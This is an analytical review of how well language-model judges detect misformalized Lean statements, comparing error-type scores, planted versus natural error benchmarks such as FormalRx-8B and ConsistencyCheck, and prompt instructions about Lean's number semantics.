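| Type of error | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini Flash | GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Lean concept or operation | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
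| Missing, extra or incomplete content | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Quantifiers, ranges and indexing | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Wrong number domain | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Fault in the source problem | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Wrong logical structure | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

All six model variants tested had higher F1 scores for missing content than for quantifier or domain errors. This suggests that judges find missing content more easily, but F1 also depends on how common an error is, and the paper doesn't give the number of problems with each type. If a type occurs in 14 of the 92 problems, which is about the average, a judge that flags every problem gets an F1 of 0.26. If it occurs in 30, the same judge gets 0.49. GPT-5.2's 0.27 on number domains could therefore be no better than flagging everything, and part of the lead for missing content could come from such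 errors being more common.

Each type has about 14 real errors, so one more miss lowers recall by 7 percentage points, and the gap between Sonnet's 0.39 and GPT-5.2's 0.33 on quantifiers means little. The set shows that these judges miss few known errors and raise many false alarms, but it is too small to rank the error types with any confidence.

The categories also don't separate quantifier and domain errors cleanly. The quantifier category includes off-by-one errors, and the only positive example in its prompt is an off-by-one error, the ProofNet inequality that numbers its terms from 0. The prompts classify the missing "positive" in the divisor-sum theorem as missing content and the rounded-down fractions in "1/2 < n/9" as a wrong operation. The domain row therefore includes only some of the errors that come from number types. A judge that notices the missing "positive" but reports it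 as a domain error is penalized twice, for a false alarm under domain errors and a miss under missing content.

### Planting errors on purpose

A larger test needs more labelled errors than people have collected. Wang and colleagues produced them by damaging statements that they took to be correct:

1. They collected 17,825 pairs of English and Lean statements, 10,346 from Mathlib and the rest mostly from benchmarks.
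2. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 each pair with a list of 28 error categories and asked for one faulty version per category that fitted.
3. They ran the resulting 70,832 statements through Lean, which accepted 56,673.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each faulty version with the original and labelled the error again. The 52,521 statements that passed this check stayed in the collection.

One planted error is in Sophie Germain's identity, a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² − 2ab + 2b²)(a² + 2ab + 2b²). The faulty version omits the brackets around the first factor, so only its last term, 2b², multiplies the second factor. For a = 2 and b = 0 the left side is 16 and the right side is 4, but Lean accepts the statement because the types haven't changed.

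Each planted error has exactly one label, chosen by a priority rule if two categories fit. The categories fall into three groups: errors of mathematical meaning, errors in constraints, and errors caused by Lean's arithmetic or order of operations. Using ℕ in place of ℤ is an "object type error" or a "domain constraint error", depending on whether the change affects the algebra. Truncated subtraction is a "truncation error", and omitting the condition "positive" has its own category.

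The list has no category for errors in quantifier order. It includes "quantifier strengthening", whose definition mentions replacing "there exists" with "for all" or enlarging the domain, and "quantifier weakening" for the reverse. Swapping `∀ n, ∃ C` to `∃ C, ∀ n` changes neither the quantifiers themselves nor their domains. An annotator could still file the swap under strengthening, but the definitions don't ensure that the collection contains any such swaps. The names also suit conclusions better than hypotheses, because strengthening a hypothesis weakens the theorem.

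Among the planted errors, 13.8% are missing premises and about 13% are quantifier errors (7.3% weakenings and 5.7% strengthenings). In the algebra exercises, by contrast, missing hypotheses outnumbered wrong quantifiers 28 to 1. The planted shares aren't evidence against that ratio, because Claude wrote one faulty version for every category that fitted. A category's share therefore reflects how many statements could contain that error and how often the faulty version compiles.

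Experts approved 78.3% of the 240 planted errors they examined. In a separate check of 200 labels, 98% were correct. The labels on the supposedly correct statements are less certain. Wang and colleagues left out miniF2F and ProofNet because of known errors, but they used all 325 ProverBench statements and 5,505 of the 5,560 in FormalMATH. Static checkers have found counterexamples in both of these datasets, so some statements labelled correct are almost certainly misformalizations.

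### The same judges on planted and natural errors

Wang and colleagues trained FormalRx-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 80% of this material. The model judges whether a statement is faithful and, if not, identifies the error category, locates the faulty code and writes a correction. On the 7,030 test statements, three-quarters of them faulty, its F1 was 0.88 for judging faithfulness and 0.71 for identifying the error category.

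The F1 of 0.88 is only slightly better than the 0.86 a judge would get by rejecting every statement, because so many statements in the test are faulty. Recall and the share of correct statements that a judge rejects are more informative. The table shows both for the planted errors and for ConsistencyCheck, a set of expert-labelled miniF2F and ProofNet statements whose errors arose naturally. The shares of rejected correct statements are calculated from the published precision and recall, using the paper's estimate that about a third of the ConsistencyCheck statements are faulty.

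| Judge | Planted: errors caught | Planted: correct ones rejected | Planted: F1 | Natural: errors caught | Natural: correct ones rejected | Natural: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B | 83.6% | 18% | 0.88 | 65.4% | 27% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 23% | 0.88 | 49.0% | 2% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 81.2% | 28% | 0.85 | 72.6% | 14% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6% | 55% | 0.88 | 67.7% | 8% | 0.74 |
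| GPT-5.2 | 89.9% | 58% | 0.86 | 87.2% | 36% | 0.68 |
| Rejecting everything | 100% | 100% | 0.86 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

In the test with planted errors, GPT-5.2 rejected more than half of the correct statements, yet its F1 was only slightly below that of FormalRx-8B. DeepSeek-V3.2, which isn't in the table, also had an F1 of 0.86, even though it rejected about 97% of the correct statements.

FormalRx-8B's F1 fell from 0.88 on planted errors to 0.60 on natural ones. Part of the drop occurred because faulty statements are rarer in ConsistencyCheck. Even if the model had kept the same recall and rate of false rejections, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.76. The rest occurred because the model caught a smaller share of the errors and rejected a larger share of the correct statements. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.57 on the natural errors without this training, so training on planted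 errors helped only a little there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison on planted errors favours their model, because it had trained on similar examples and the general models had not.

The general models also performed differently on the two sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84.5% of the planted errors but only 49.0% of the natural ones, though it rejected almost no correct statements in the natural set. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, caught 68.8% of the natural errors. The newer model may have caught fewer because it accepts more small deviations that the annotators counted as errors, such as an unneeded hypothesis, and not because it interprets Lean less accurately.

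FormalRx-8B scored 0.50 on EPLA, the collection of expert-annotated pairs of formal statements. BLEU, which measures only shared words and not mathematical meaning, also scored 0.50 by rejecting most statements.

None of these results shows which kinds of error the judges miss. Wang and colleagues publish only an overall verdict score and an overall category score, not broken down by category. The category score also varies strangely with model size, from 0.73 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.51 at 4 billion and 0.71 at 8 billion. ConsistencyCheck and EPLA only label items right or wrong, so nobody could score the categories on natural errors.

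### Mechanical edits as training data

An earlier method, FormalAlign (Lu et al., 2025), gives each pair of English and Lean statements an alignment score. It is trained partly with a contrastive objective, which rewards a model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs are made mechanically by changing a constant or an exponent, adding a variable, changing a variable's type, negating an equation, or pairing a text with the wrong statement.

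Wang and colleagues applied these edits to their own 17,825 pairs, producing 36,324 faulty statements that Lean accepted, and trained a judge on the result. On their test, the judge's precision was 0.97 but its recall was 0.05, because it labeled nearly everything correct. The untrained Qwen3-8B had detected 87% of the same errors, though it also rejected many correct statements. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge had learned to detect traces of mechanical editing, which are absent when an error involves a quantifier, a connective or a missing condition.

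This experiment tested FormalAlign's training data in a different model, so it doesn't show how FormalAlign itself would have scored. The test errors also came from the same process as FormalRx's training data, which put the mechanical edits at a disadvantage. Still, the recall of 0.05 is a reason for caution when measuring a judge with planted errors, because a judge can do well on errors planted one way and miss almost all of those planted another way. FormalRx-8B also did worse on natural errors than on planted ones, though its drop was smaller.

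#### A diagnosis compared with a bare verdict

A judge that names the error could also help a translator fix it. Wang and colleagues had Goedel-Formalizer-8B write eight translations for each of 100 problems, and a DeepSeek model judged at least one translation correct for 42 problems. They then returned rejected translations for up to three rounds of revision. The number of problems with a translation judged correct rose from 42 to 49 with FormalRx's diagnosis, which included the type of error, its location and a corrected statement, and to 44 with LeanScorer, which reported only that the translation was wrong.

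The difference is five problems, and the formalizer could have copied the corrected statement it received, so the experiment doesn't show that naming the type of error helps. FormalRx also rejected some correct translations, and revision made the results worse on a few problems.

### Telling a judge how Lean reads numbers

If judges overlook number types because they read Lean as ordinary mathematics, one remedy is to explain Lean's rules in the prompt. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* does this for one of its judges, which compares each formal statement with the sentence it translates. The prompt lists these rules: `ℕ` contains 0, subtraction in `ℕ` stops at 0, integer division rounds down, and division by 0 gives 0. The judge must reject a statement if such a rule changes its meaning for some permitted value. It must also check that the quantifiers in "for all x, there exists y" stay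 in order, and it must quote the source passage that the statement translates before giving a verdict. The prompt also includes the definitions of the Mathlib names in the statement.

The study used GPT-5.4-mini for this judge and took the majority of three answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the translations and also served as a separate judge that scored the final results. The main runs took place in September and October 2026, so these are much newer judges than those in the 92-problem test, though both are the smaller, cheaper models of their families. The researchers compared the verdicts with their own annotations of 25 first drafts per benchmark:

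| Judge | Benchmark | Unfaithful statements missed | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, with the instructions | ProofNet | 73.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with the instructions | miniF2F | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring the results | ProofNet | 72.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring the results | miniF2F | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Even with detailed instructions on types and default values, the judge missed most of the unfaithful ProofNet statements. It did much better on miniF2F's competition problems. These rates are based on only 13 errors in the ProofNet sample and 6 in the miniF2F sample. Before weighting, GPT-5.4-mini caught 7 of the 13 ProofNet errors and wrongly rejected 2 of the 12 faithful drafts. The published miss rate is higher because the drafts are weighted to represent the whole benchmark, and the missed errors evidently have large weights.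 With 13 cases, it is hard to say whether the true miss rate is closer to a half or to three-quarters.

It is also unclear how much the instructions helped, because the study's ablations remove a whole judge at a time rather than individual instructions. Without the statement judge, the share of ProofNet outputs that passed every remaining check but were wrong rose from 9.0% to 15.2%. The judge is therefore a useful filter, but a shorter prompt would presumably keep some of that benefit. Both percentages are probably too low, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which labeled the wrong outputs, misses some errors on ProofNet.

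#### A correct rejection with an incomplete explanation

One ProofNet exercise from the study's log shows how a judge can look for the right hazard and still overlook the main error. The exercise concerns a prime p of the form 4t + 1. It asks for a proof that a is a primitive root modulo p if and only if −a is. (A primitive root modulo p is a number whose powers give every nonzero remainder modulo p.) The translator wrote:

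```
theorem exercise_9_18 {p : ℕ} (hp : p.Prime) (h : p % 4 = 1) (a : ℕ) :
    (IsPrimitiveRoot a p) ↔ (IsPrimitiveRoot (p - a) p)
```

The judge rejected this, objecting that `p - a` is a truncated subtraction and that nothing in the statement treats a as a number modulo p. Both objections are accurate, since p − a becomes 0 when a is larger than p. But the reasons it passed to the translator don't mention the definition of `IsPrimitiveRoot`, which was in the judge's prompt. In Mathlib, `IsPrimitiveRoot a p` means that aᵖ = 1 and that p divides every exponent l with aˡ = 1. The only natural number with aᵖ = 1 is 1, and since 1¹ = 1, p would then have to divide 1. No natural number satisfies the condition, so both sides of the "if and only if" are always false and the theorem is trivially true, with or without the truncated subtraction.

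The translator followed the objections and moved a to `ZMod p`, the integers modulo p. Its next attempt left out an argument, and the one after that used a nonexistent name, `ZMod.IsPrimitiveRoot`. Lean rejected both. A faithful version needs `ZMod p` and the exponent p − 1, as in `IsPrimitiveRoot a (p - 1)`, because p − 1 is the smallest positive exponent for which a primitive root's power is 1 modulo p. The recorded feedback did not point to the exponent.

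#### Adding another judge

The same study used another judge to list the claims in the English text and check that each one appears in the Lean version. This should catch dropped conditions and conclusions, but the judge missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement judge had missed, so running both caught few additional errors. GPT-5.4-mini served as both judges, which may explain some of the overlap. Using a different model might help, but the similar miss rates of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ProofNet don't show whether they miss the same statements.
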